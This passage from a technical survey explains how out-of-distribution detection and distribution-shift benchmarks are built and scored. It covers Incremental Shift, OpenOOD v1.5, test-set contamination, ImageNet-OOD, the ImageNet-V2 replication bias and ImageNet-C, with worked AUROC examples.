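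*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also objects that the divergence can be hard to estimate because it involves a maximum over so many classifiers. The joint error is a more basic obstacle. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that quantifying it usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new distribution. A developer who has those could measure the model's accuracy on them directly.

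The bound has been more useful as a guide to training. It favors features that keep training error low while making the two datasets hard to tell apart, such as those found by structural correspondence learning.

### The Incremental Shift benchmark

A single distance also cannot show whether an image is far away because of its content or its style. Long and colleagues therefore measured the two separately in their graded benchmark, Incremental Shift. They multiply each CLIP embedding f by a square matrix W and cut the result in two:

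f_sem = the first half of fW, and f_cov = the second half of fW.

The first half is meant to hold the semantic content and the second half the covariate content, such as style, lighting and image quality. W is trained to be orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the embedding without losing information.

The matrix W, which splits an embedding into a semantic half and a covariate half, is learned from text alone because captions are easy to edit. For the caption "a photo of a dog", one variant changes the object ("a photo of a truck") and another changes the style ("a sketch of a dog"). Training pulls the semantic halves of the two dog captions together and pushes that of the truck caption away. It also pulls the covariate halves of the two photo captions together and pushes that of the sketch caption away. Because CLIP gives images and captions similar embeddings, W can also split the embedding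 of an image.

To check the split, Long and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by choosing the class name with the closest embedding. Accuracy was 70.1% with the whole embedding, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the covariate half still contains a little information about content.

The semantic shift of a test image is the distance from its semantic half to the tenth-closest semantic half in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The covariate shift is the same distance for the other half. Long and colleagues computed both for about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. They divided each scale into eight levels, which made a grid of 64 subsets. The semantic scale runs from subspecies of animals that ImageNet includes to things like gaskets.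 The covariate scale runs from clear photographs centred on an object to synthetic images and low-resolution ones without colour.

The subsets differ greatly in size. The one with the least shift of both kinds has 472,201 images, while the one with the least semantic and the most covariate shift has none. Content and style are correlated in ImageNet-21K. Long and colleagues left out the subsets that were too small for a fair test.

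They then tested eight detectors on a network trained on ImageNet and report that AUROC rose by nearly 40% for most of them between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. The fitted slopes suggest that this figure is in percentage points and describes about half of the detectors well. The detector that uses the highest class probability gained 5.6 points per level, or about 39 over the seven steps. By the same arithmetic, a nearest-neighbour detector gained about 46 points, a Mahalanobis detector about 25, and GradNorm and RankFeat less than 10 each. Covariate shift had much less effect, and most detectors did slightly worse as it grew.

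Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, with 5,000 images for each of the 64 combinations, to cover styles that ImageNet-21K lacks. Five of the eight detectors did better on these images as the covariate shift grew. The Mahalanobis detector gained slightly more per level from covariate shift (2.9 points) than from semantic shift (2.7). They suggest that a modest change of style makes the content harder to recognise, while a drastic one, such as a paper cut-out, looks unfamiliar in itself.

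The benchmark uses CLIP as a "referee", assuming that CLIP learned from enough data to represent all these images accurately. The grid may also favour some detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector had the steepest semantic slope, and the grid's levels are themselves based on nearest-neighbour distances, though in a different network. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may respond to details that CLIP does not capture. If so, the grid would be a poor scale for those two detectors.

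### Does measured distance predict harm?

Researchers studying generalisation want to know whether a model's errors increase with distance from the training data. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this with Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two large pretrained models that forecast a series of numbers from its recent past. They applied both models, without further training, to road traffic data from three datasets, METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and LargeST-SD.

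For each dataset they made three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of road sensors to another. They measured each shift mainly with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the data falls. For the sets A and B above, it is 1.0 and about 1.6.

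The distances below are comparable only within a dataset, because METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds, while LargeST-SD records vehicle counts. A positive change means the forecasts got worse.

| Dataset and shift | W₁ | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, new sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
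| PEMS-BAY, new sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| LargeST-SD, weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD, new sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The off-peak shift was the largest in every dataset, and both models' errors fell under it. Chronos-2's worst result came from the smallest shift in LargeST-SD. Across the 18 evaluations, the Spearman correlation between distance and the change in error, which compares only their rankings, was −0.51.

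That figure doesn't show that larger shifts are safer. The 18 points are not independent, since both models were tested on the same nine shifts. When Bishi and colleagues averaged the two models' results, the correlation was −0.47 (p = 0.20), which is weak evidence of any relationship. Off-peak traffic may also be easier to forecast for any method. When they instead measured how much of its advantage over a simple historical average each model lost, the correlation was +0.02. LargeST-SD weekends were still the worst case by this measure. The safest reading is that distance did not help identify the shifts that harmed performance.

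The design of the forecasters explains part of this. Both models rescale each stretch of data by its own mean and standard deviation, make a forecast, and then undo the rescaling. For such a forecaster f, any a > 0 and any b,

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.

If every reading rises by 1,000 vehicles, the Wasserstein distance becomes 1,000. The error stays the same, because the model removes the increase before it makes a forecast and adds it back afterwards, so the forecast also rises by 1,000.

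This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bishi and colleagues also computed the distance on rescaled data, and the correlation was −0.56. The measure also ignores the order of the readings, so the distance between two days with the same readings at different hours would be zero. Timing could matter a lot on weekends. On LargeST-SD, the error of Chronos-2 rose by 67% on Saturdays and only 2% on Sundays.

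Further tests with a different model, trained on LargeST-SD itself, suggest that the most important factor is whether the training data include weekends. The model's average weekend error was 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes when it was trained only on weekdays, and 15.4 when it was trained on a random sample of the same size that included weekends.

These results all come from traffic data and two pretrained models. Bishi and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and forecasting loss across separate datasets. Distance may therefore be more useful for predicting which datasets will be hard to forecast than which conditions within a dataset will be hard.

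A total distance also doesn't show how a change is spread over an input. In a 32 × 32 pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.2 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 6.4, and so does changing an 8 × 8 patch by 0.8. The first change affects the whole object, while the second may affect only a corner of the background.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, varied severity and scope separately by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images at ten levels of severity and in regions of different sizes. They tested a classifier that adjusts itself to unlabelled test images. Its errors rose sharply with severity when the noise covered a large region, but hardly changed when the region was small.

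Their theory gives a reason. They suppose that an image depends on a part c, which determines its class, and a part s, which covers everything that can change without affecting the class, such as camera angle or background. If s can affect every pixel, their proof that the class can be recovered requires

distance of s from the training data ≤ D/(2J),

where D is the gap between the image's class and the closest other class at the edge of the training data, and J is a limit on how fast the image changes as c and s change. A cat seen slightly from the side is still recognisable, but from behind it might be confused with another animal. If s affects only a few pixels and the rest are enough to identify the class, the proof needs no limit on distance at all. A cow is still a cow with the moon behind it.

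The experiments support this only in part. The noise test used one adaptive method, which differs from the procedure in the proofs. Kong and colleagues also tested their own procedure on artificial data, where changes that affected every feature should have become harder to handle as distance increased. Accuracy was 78% at the smallest distance and between 69% and 72% at the three larger ones. Each figure comes from 50 single-example runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

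Where a small change occurs also matters. Kong and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 7 whose top stroke is altered until it looks like a 1. Only a few pixels differ, but the rest of the image is no longer enough to identify the digit.

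## How are test sets of unfamiliar classes built, and how do detectors fare on them?

Researchers usually test OOD detectors by pairing the training dataset with datasets of other classes, after removing any images that show a training class. Most detectors do worse on near sets than on far ones. The gap is 2 to 5 points of AUROC in some benchmarks and close to 20 in others, and some detectors do better on the near sets. Part of this variation comes from mistakes in building the test sets, which can change a score by more than the usual difference between two detectors.

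### The steps in OpenOOD v1.5

Building a test set starts with fixing the list of training classes, because a class is unfamiliar only if it is not on that list. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues train classifiers on the dataset's standard training images. They use 9,000 of its test images as the in-distribution part of the test and keep the other 1,000 for tuning.

They then choose public datasets with other classes and sort them into near and far, by content for the CIFAR datasets and by difficulty for ImageNet.

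| Training set | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes, and Places365 has photographs of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, while NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The near score gives each dataset equal weight, regardless of size, so each NINCO image counts about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image.

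The next step is to remove images that show a training class. For CIFAR-10, this meant leaving out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Scene photographs can show CIFAR-10 classes even when their labels do not name them, since a picture of a street may contain cars and trucks.

The last step is to hold out a tuning set. Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour detector. Some earlier researchers chose them using the test images, which made their results look better than they would be on new data. Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet, and they allow no tuning class to appear in the test. The CIFAR tuning images come from a near set and the ImageNet ones from a far set, so the chosen settings may still favour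 near sets on CIFAR and far sets on ImageNet.

Some detectors also train on example outliers, which must be chosen with the same care. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, dropped the 200 in Tiny ImageNet and another 203 related to CIFAR, and used the remaining 597.

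Training outliers can give a detector an advantage if they resemble the test images, even when their classes are different. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give no class a high probability on outliers, has an AUROC of 88.3% on the near sets for CIFAR-100 but only 81.4% on the far sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near score to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

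### Contaminated and damaged test sets

People who build OOD test sets often miss images that show a training class. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who made NINCO, examined the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. They report in *In or Out?* (2023) that in some sets, more than half of the images contained objects from the training classes.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let A be a detector's AUROC on images that really are new, and let c be the share of the OOD set that shows training classes. If the detector scores those images like any other ID image, each has a 50% chance of looking more unusual than a random ID image. The measured value is then

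measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 50%.

Even a perfect detector would score only 95% with 10% contamination and 75% with 50%. Its FPR@95 would be 9.5% and 47.5% respectively, instead of zero, because the detector correctly accepts most of the contaminating images and the benchmark counts each of these acceptances as an error.

Contamination can also put detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a fifth of the images in an OOD set show training classes in a slightly unusual photographic style. One detector responds only to content and has an AUROC of 95% on the new classes and 50% on the contaminating images. Another responds partly to style and has AUROCs of 90% and 80%. On the whole set, the first detector's AUROC is 86% and the second's is 88%, so the detector that is worse at finding new classes scores higher.

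Class names are a common source of labelling errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that an older test set, ImageNet-O, includes "pastry dough" although ImageNet already has the class "dough". Another test set includes "basin", whose photographs are often indistinguishable from those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class. This problem probably affects near sets more, because their builders look for classes that resemble the training ones. Some of the gap between near and far scores may therefore come from these errors.

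Far sets can have the opposite fault and be too easy. Earlier researchers often used LSUN-R and TIN-R, resized versions of two image collections, but Zhang and colleagues exclude them because the images contain obvious artefacts. A detector can pick out such images by the artefacts alone.

### How large is the gap?

The table below gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for seven detectors that work on an already trained classifier. Relative Mahalanobis is a version of the Mahalanobis detector meant for near sets. ViM combines the classifier's class scores with information from its internal features. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH sets many activations to zero.

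| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | Gap | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 2.7 | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 | 55.4% | 74.3% | 18.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 2.4 | 77.0% | 86.4% | 9.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 2.3 | 71.1% | 90.2% | 19.1 |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 4.8 | 72.1% | 92.7% | 20.6 |
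| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 3.3 | 77.4% | 93.7% | 16.3 |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 3.2 | 78.2% | 95.7% | 17.6 |

The CIFAR-10 gaps are smaller, but they say more about the effect of similar content, since only the ImageNet groups depend on difficulty.

CIFAR-100 fits the pattern less well, although its groups also depend on content. At least seven of the 20 detectors that work on a trained classifier did better on its near sets than on its far sets, though for a couple of them the difference is tiny. Using the highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 80.3% on near sets and 77.8% on far ones. Detectors that use distance in the network's features did better on far sets, as usual. Mahalanobis had 58.7% on near sets and 69.4% on far ones, and ViM had 75.0% and 81.7%. One possible reason is that the classifier spreads its probability over several known animals when the image shows an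 unfamiliar one, while a texture may happen to match a single class strongly.

The ranking of detectors also changes with distance. On ImageNet, ASH and ReAct come first and second on both the near and far sets, but the order below them is very different. ViM is third of 19 on the far sets and fourteenth on the near ones, while relative Mahalanobis is fourth on the near sets and fourteenth on the far ones. Across all 19 detectors, the rank correlation between near and far scores is about 0.42. Most of this agreement comes from four detectors that do badly on both. Among the 15 with near scores above 70%, the correlation is about −0.17.

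Zhang and colleagues describe near AUROC as roughly proportional to far AUROC on ImageNet, and expect progress on one to help with the other. This seems to hold when comparing a poor detector with a decent one, but far scores help little in choosing between decent ones. The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain, though, because the top eight near scores lie within 2.3 points of each other and each comes from one trained network.

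The dataset, the classifier and how it is trained can affect results as much as the distance does. ASH is the best of the 19 detectors on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is far behind the highest class probability. ASH and ReAct both get much worse when the classifier is a transformer, while relative Mahalanobis improves. Changes to training can also help mainly at one distance. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near score on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. It raised the far score only from 95.7% to 96.1%, but that score had little room to improve.

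### Plankton and bubbles

Most near and far sets come from different collections than the training data, so a detector may respond to the change of source instead of the new class. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, avoided this by dividing one dataset of 92 categories of plankton and suspended particles from Daya Bay in China. They trained classifiers on 54 categories. The near set has 26 other kinds of organism, and the far set has 12 categories of clutter, such as bubbles and body fragments.

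Biological similarity was only one criterion for the near categories, many of which are organisms related to the training classes but rarer or less important for monitoring. Han and colleagues also made a second far group from seven ordinary image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and street-view digits. They tested 22 detectors, and the table shows AUROCs for six of them.

| Detector | Other organisms (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | Ordinary image datasets (far) |
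|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Highest class probability | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| ReAct | 93.7% | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| ASH | 91.9% | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Sixteen of the 22 detectors scored higher on the near organisms than on the bubbles and particles. As with CIFAR-100, the detectors that measure distance mostly did better on far inputs, while several that rely on class scores did worse.

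However, this comparison is flawed because Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and reported each detector with whichever network gave it the best AUROC, choosing separately for near and far. Only five detectors have the same network in both sets of results. Two of these, Mahalanobis and another detector based on internal features, did worse on the near set, by about 3 and 5 points. The other three did better on it, by less than 2 points. Choosing networks by their test results also somewhat inflates all the scores.

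A detector with a high AUROC can still accept a lot of clutter. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the target plankton, ViM also accepts 14% of the bubbles and particles and 23% of the other organisms. If a camera recorded 100 target organisms and 900 bubbles, ViM would keep 95 of the organisms and about 124 bubbles, so more than half of the images it kept would be bubbles. Keeping 99% of the target plankton would mean accepting 46% of the clutter.

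### Patient records

Researchers have adapted the same approach to tables of numbers, although without new classes. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) used two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and trained networks to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The two possible outcomes are the same for every patient, so the tests measure how well detectors recognize changed inputs.

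One study built near and far tests from two patient databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. For the near tests, it trained detectors on one group of patients, such as those over 70, and used the remaining patients as outliers. For the far tests, it trained them on one database and took the outliers from the other. The best detectors had AUROCs of almost 100% on the far tests. On the near tests, the best AUROC was about 52% when patients were split by age in eICU, 61% by ethnicity in eICU, and 80% by the unit that first treated them in MIMIC-IV.

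A score of 52% on the near test doesn't necessarily mean the detectors are bad, since a patient of 69 and one of 71 may have almost identical records. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore made a third kind of test in which the difference is large by design. They multiplied one feature in ordinary patients' records by 10, 100 or 1,000, and repeated this with 100 different choices of feature.

These are some of the AUROCs with eICU as the training data. The autoencoder is a network that compresses a record and tries to reconstruct it, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual record.

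| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Highest class probability, ResNet | 49.4% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| Highest class probability, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |

With a ResNet classifier, the highest class probability became less reliable for detecting altered patients as their values became more absurd. An AUROC of 16.8% means an ordinary patient looked more unusual than an altered one about 83% of the time.

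For example, suppose a simple classifier's class score is the value of one feature, x, which it converts to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2, the probability is 88%. Multiplying x by 10 raises it to more than 99.9999%, so the altered patient looks like an exceptionally clear case. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same overconfidence when they plotted the confidence of larger networks. It rose with distance from the training data, though in the transformer it rose in some directions and fell in others.

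The multiplier is also an imperfect measure of distance. Values of zero stay zero however large the multiplier is, which may be one reason even the better detectors level off at about 90%.

### Objects in a scene

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it. Unlike an image classifier, which labels every image, it may draw no box around an unfamiliar object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) introduces near, far and "farther" test sets for object detectors.

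Montoya and colleagues started from an existing benchmark that counted every predicted box in its OOD images as a mistake, on the assumption that no training class appeared there. Many of the images did contain training classes, including unlabelled people and dining tables with only the food and cutlery labelled. They used the labels to remove the obvious cases, then inspected the remaining images by eye.

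For models trained on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, Montoya and colleagues put images of objects similar to those classes in the near group. Foxes are near because VOC has dogs, and laptops are near because it has televisions. After adding more images from the same sources, they had 2,082 near images and 2,117 far ones. A third group, called farther, has 3,568 images and is for models trained on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. They call it farther because CLIP embeddings showed less similarity between its images and BDD100K.

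The usual metrics, such as AUROC, cover only objects that the model has drawn a box around. In one combination of model and test set in the old benchmark, 59% of the images had no box above the model's confidence threshold. If a model draws boxes around only ten of 100 unfamiliar objects, and the OOD score separates those ten perfectly from familiar objects, the AUROC is 100% even though the model missed the other 90.

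Montoya and colleagues therefore also measured the share of unfamiliar objects that the system found and flagged. It was about 14% for near objects, while for farther ones it was about 3% with methods that use the model's class scores and about 9% with methods that use its internal features. The system was also more likely to give near objects the label of a training class. A fox, for example, is easier to find than an object unlike anything in training, but also easier to mistake for a dog. AUROC differed little between the near and far groups.

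The farther results are harder to interpret because they come from models with different training data. Those models were also less accurate on their own training classes, with average precision between 31% and 33%, against 49% to 70% for the VOC models, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison between near and far avoids this problem because it uses the same models, and the systems still missed more of the far objects.

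The new measures depend on complete labels. If a system correctly flags an unfamiliar object that nobody labelled, the detection counts as an error in the precision measure.

### What do the detectors respond to?

When images of a new class also look different from the training data, a good score does not show which difference the detector responded to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to change the class while leaving the appearance much the same. They took their images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers had collected them in the same way as ImageNet's, and removed classes in several rounds:

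- They removed every ImageNet class, along with its broader and narrower categories. "Frozen dessert" had to go because ImageNet has "ice cream".
- They removed all living things, because the hierarchy of classes is inconsistent about them. For example, it does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle".
- They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as familiar. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it.
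- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's, which ruled out pairs such as viola and violin. They then spent another six hours checking for mislabelled images.

After cleaning, ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The cleaning also removed many of the new classes most like the training ones, so the dataset cannot be used to test, for instance, whether a detector would flag a new species of animal.

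Yang and colleagues compared new classes, using ImageNet-OOD, with familiar classes in new styles, using ImageNet-R. They split each dataset into 100 groups by each image's distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a network trained without labels on a separate image collection. At similar distances, newer detectors such as ViM and ReAct had higher AUROCs on the new styles than on the new classes, so they were more likely to flag a painting of a familiar object than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

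Even a trivial change in appearance could have a large effect on how detectors ranked an image. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but the photograph's position in a ranking with the ImageNet-OOD images fell by 38.4% for ViM's score and 39.6% for ReAct's. They also applied detectors to networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes, and the scores still responded strongly to changes in appearance.

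In Long and colleagues' graded benchmark, by contrast, semantic shift affected most detectors much more than covariate shift did. The two experiments use different networks to measure distance, and equal steps in class and style may not be equally noticeable on either scale. The results may also differ because Long and colleagues changed the style of new classes, while ImageNet-R changes the style of familiar ones.

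OpenOOD v1.5 offers separate evidence that detectors react to style. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes to the ID half of the test, which a detector should accept. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. For the detector that uses the highest class probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

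Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 kinds of network. On ImageNet-OOD, they found that newer detectors were hardly any better at identifying new classes than using the highest class probability.

### Detecting mistakes instead of new classes

If detectors are only slightly better at finding new classes, something else must explain their higher scores on other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier gets wrong.

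Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of its ID test images. Detector A scores a new-class image as more unusual than a correctly labelled ID image 90% of the time, and as more unusual than a mislabelled one 50% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Detector B has the same 90% for correctly labelled images but 70% for mislabelled ones, so its AUROC is 86%. B is no better than A at separating new-class images from correctly labelled ones, and its AUROC is four points higher only because it scores mislabelled images as less unusual.

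Whether this counts as progress depends on what the detector is for. Yang and colleagues describe a view, which they associate with Averly and Chao among others, that a detector should flag any input the model gets wrong. An image is ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise. For a cat-dog classifier, an airplane is therefore always OOD, but a blurred cat is OOD only if the classifier gets it wrong. Under this definition, detector B has become worse in one respect, because it is less likely to flag the mislabelled images. The studies Yang and colleagues cite all found that no newer detector beat the highest class probability at this task.

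This view settles the disagreement over corrupted photographs, since a detector should accept those that the model can still classify. It also suits anyone who wants to know when to trust an answer. But it makes test sets harder to build and compare, because nobody can list the OOD images before choosing a model, and two models tested on the same photographs will have different OOD sets. A more accurate model's remaining errors may also be harder to detect, so its detector could score worse even though the whole system makes fewer mistakes.

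It also doesn't suit every use. A biologist who sorts plankton images may want to find an unknown species to study it or add it to the training data. For that purpose, a known species that the classifier has mislabelled is a false alarm.

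## How are test sets built when the task stays the same and the inputs change?

Researchers build these test sets by collecting new inputs, altering old ones by computer, or splitting an existing dataset so that the training part lacks some conditions found in the test part. Each test input still needs a correct label, which becomes harder to guarantee as the inputs change more. The best-known examples are variants of ImageNet, which can be roughly ordered from new photographs of the same kind to paintings and sketches. Gabetni and colleagues, who class some of these variants as near and others as far, say that the distinction mainly reflects difficulty and is not a strict measure.

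### Repeating the original collection

The smallest deliberate shift comes from repeating a test set's original construction with new inputs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and called the new set ImageNet-V2. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. They then gave new paid annotators the original instructions for checking each photograph against its label.

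Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on Recht and colleagues' new test images, though it should hardly have changed. The best model got 82.9% of the original images right and 72.2% of the new ones. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The researchers also considered whether developers had overfitted to the original test set by using it for years to choose between models. If so, later models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost the same as on the original set.

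The new test set was meant to match the original in how easy its images were, as measured by selection frequency, the share of annotators who pick an image as an example of its class. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish images should too.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of two-headed ones. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 comes up heads every time and so matches a two-headed coin, though it will still land tails half the time in later flips. The Flickr candidates were probably less clear on average than ImageNet's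 images, which annotators had already filtered, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was more likely to have got it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same frequency.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates. If n annotators judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

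n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates.

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 29% of the new test set is in effect a sample of unfiltered candidates. Adding annotators reduces this share, but never to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a difference in how clear the images in the two sets were.

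The new images may still be a fair test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so a perfect classifier should not lose much accuracy on the new one. By 2020, a model trained with 300 million extra images had reduced the drop in accuracy to 7.5 percentage points.

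### Computed corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's validation images, which most researchers use as a test set (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). Their algorithms add noise, blur, simulated weather or digital faults such as compression. There are 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 altered versions, all with the original label. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test would no longer measure how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

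Severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise but only at level 4 for shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in low light. Level 3 is therefore not a fixed distance from the training data. Averages in different papers can also cover different sets of corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 19 types instead of 15.

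At the highest level of damage, the labels become doubtful. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. If nobody could recognise the object in 10% of the images, even a perfect classifier would get only about 90% right, apart from lucky guesses. Part of the drop in accuracy at that level would then come from information lost from the images.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that results on corrupted 32 × 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10 images are that size, so results on corrupted CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet-C.

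### New hospitals, countries and years

Another approach is to divide an existing dataset by something like hospital, country or time, train on some of the parts and test on the others (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, *INCONVENIENT*, 2026). Koh and colleagues made this the standard method with WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets that includes images and text. The question stays the same, for instance whether a scan shows a tumour, but everything that differs between hospitals can change at once.

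These real shifts may not be pure covariate shifts. If doctors at the new hospital use a stricter definition of a disease, for example, there is also concept shift. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues cite two studies that found such mixtures in tabular data. In one, concept shift dominated on many real tasks, and in the other, the gap between ID and OOD performance tracked label shift. A large drop in performance at a new hospital therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

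Rezaeimanesh and colleagues reverse the usual design by keeping the test population fixed and biasing the training sample. For each of 200 data tables, they set aside half the rows for testing and fit a linear model to the rest. They then select training rows that make a chosen feature look more important, look less important or appear to have the opposite effect. For example, they may look for a sample in which the feature's coefficient is at least five times as large. This lets them control the size of the shift while using real rows.

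However, their method deliberately changes the relationship between inputs and labels in the training data. They also discard any biased sample that lowers a model's AUROC (or R², for numerical predictions) by less than 0.1. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare how well models handle harmful samples, but not to measure how often biased samples are harmful.

### Unusual scenes and other media

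ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds. It can expose a classifier that relies on context, such as one that recognises a hammer mainly by the workbench under it. Its photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's, so a drop in accuracy combines the effects of pose, background and source.

Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, so Taori and colleagues compare accuracy on ObjectNet with accuracy on the same classes in ImageNet. Otherwise, a model could appear to lose accuracy just because those classes are harder than average. Taori and colleagues also mention that Borji found possible errors in ObjectNet's labels, but that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he accounted for them.

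ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch go further by changing the medium. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, while ImageNet-Sketch has only sketches. The class stays the same, but colour, texture and material can change.

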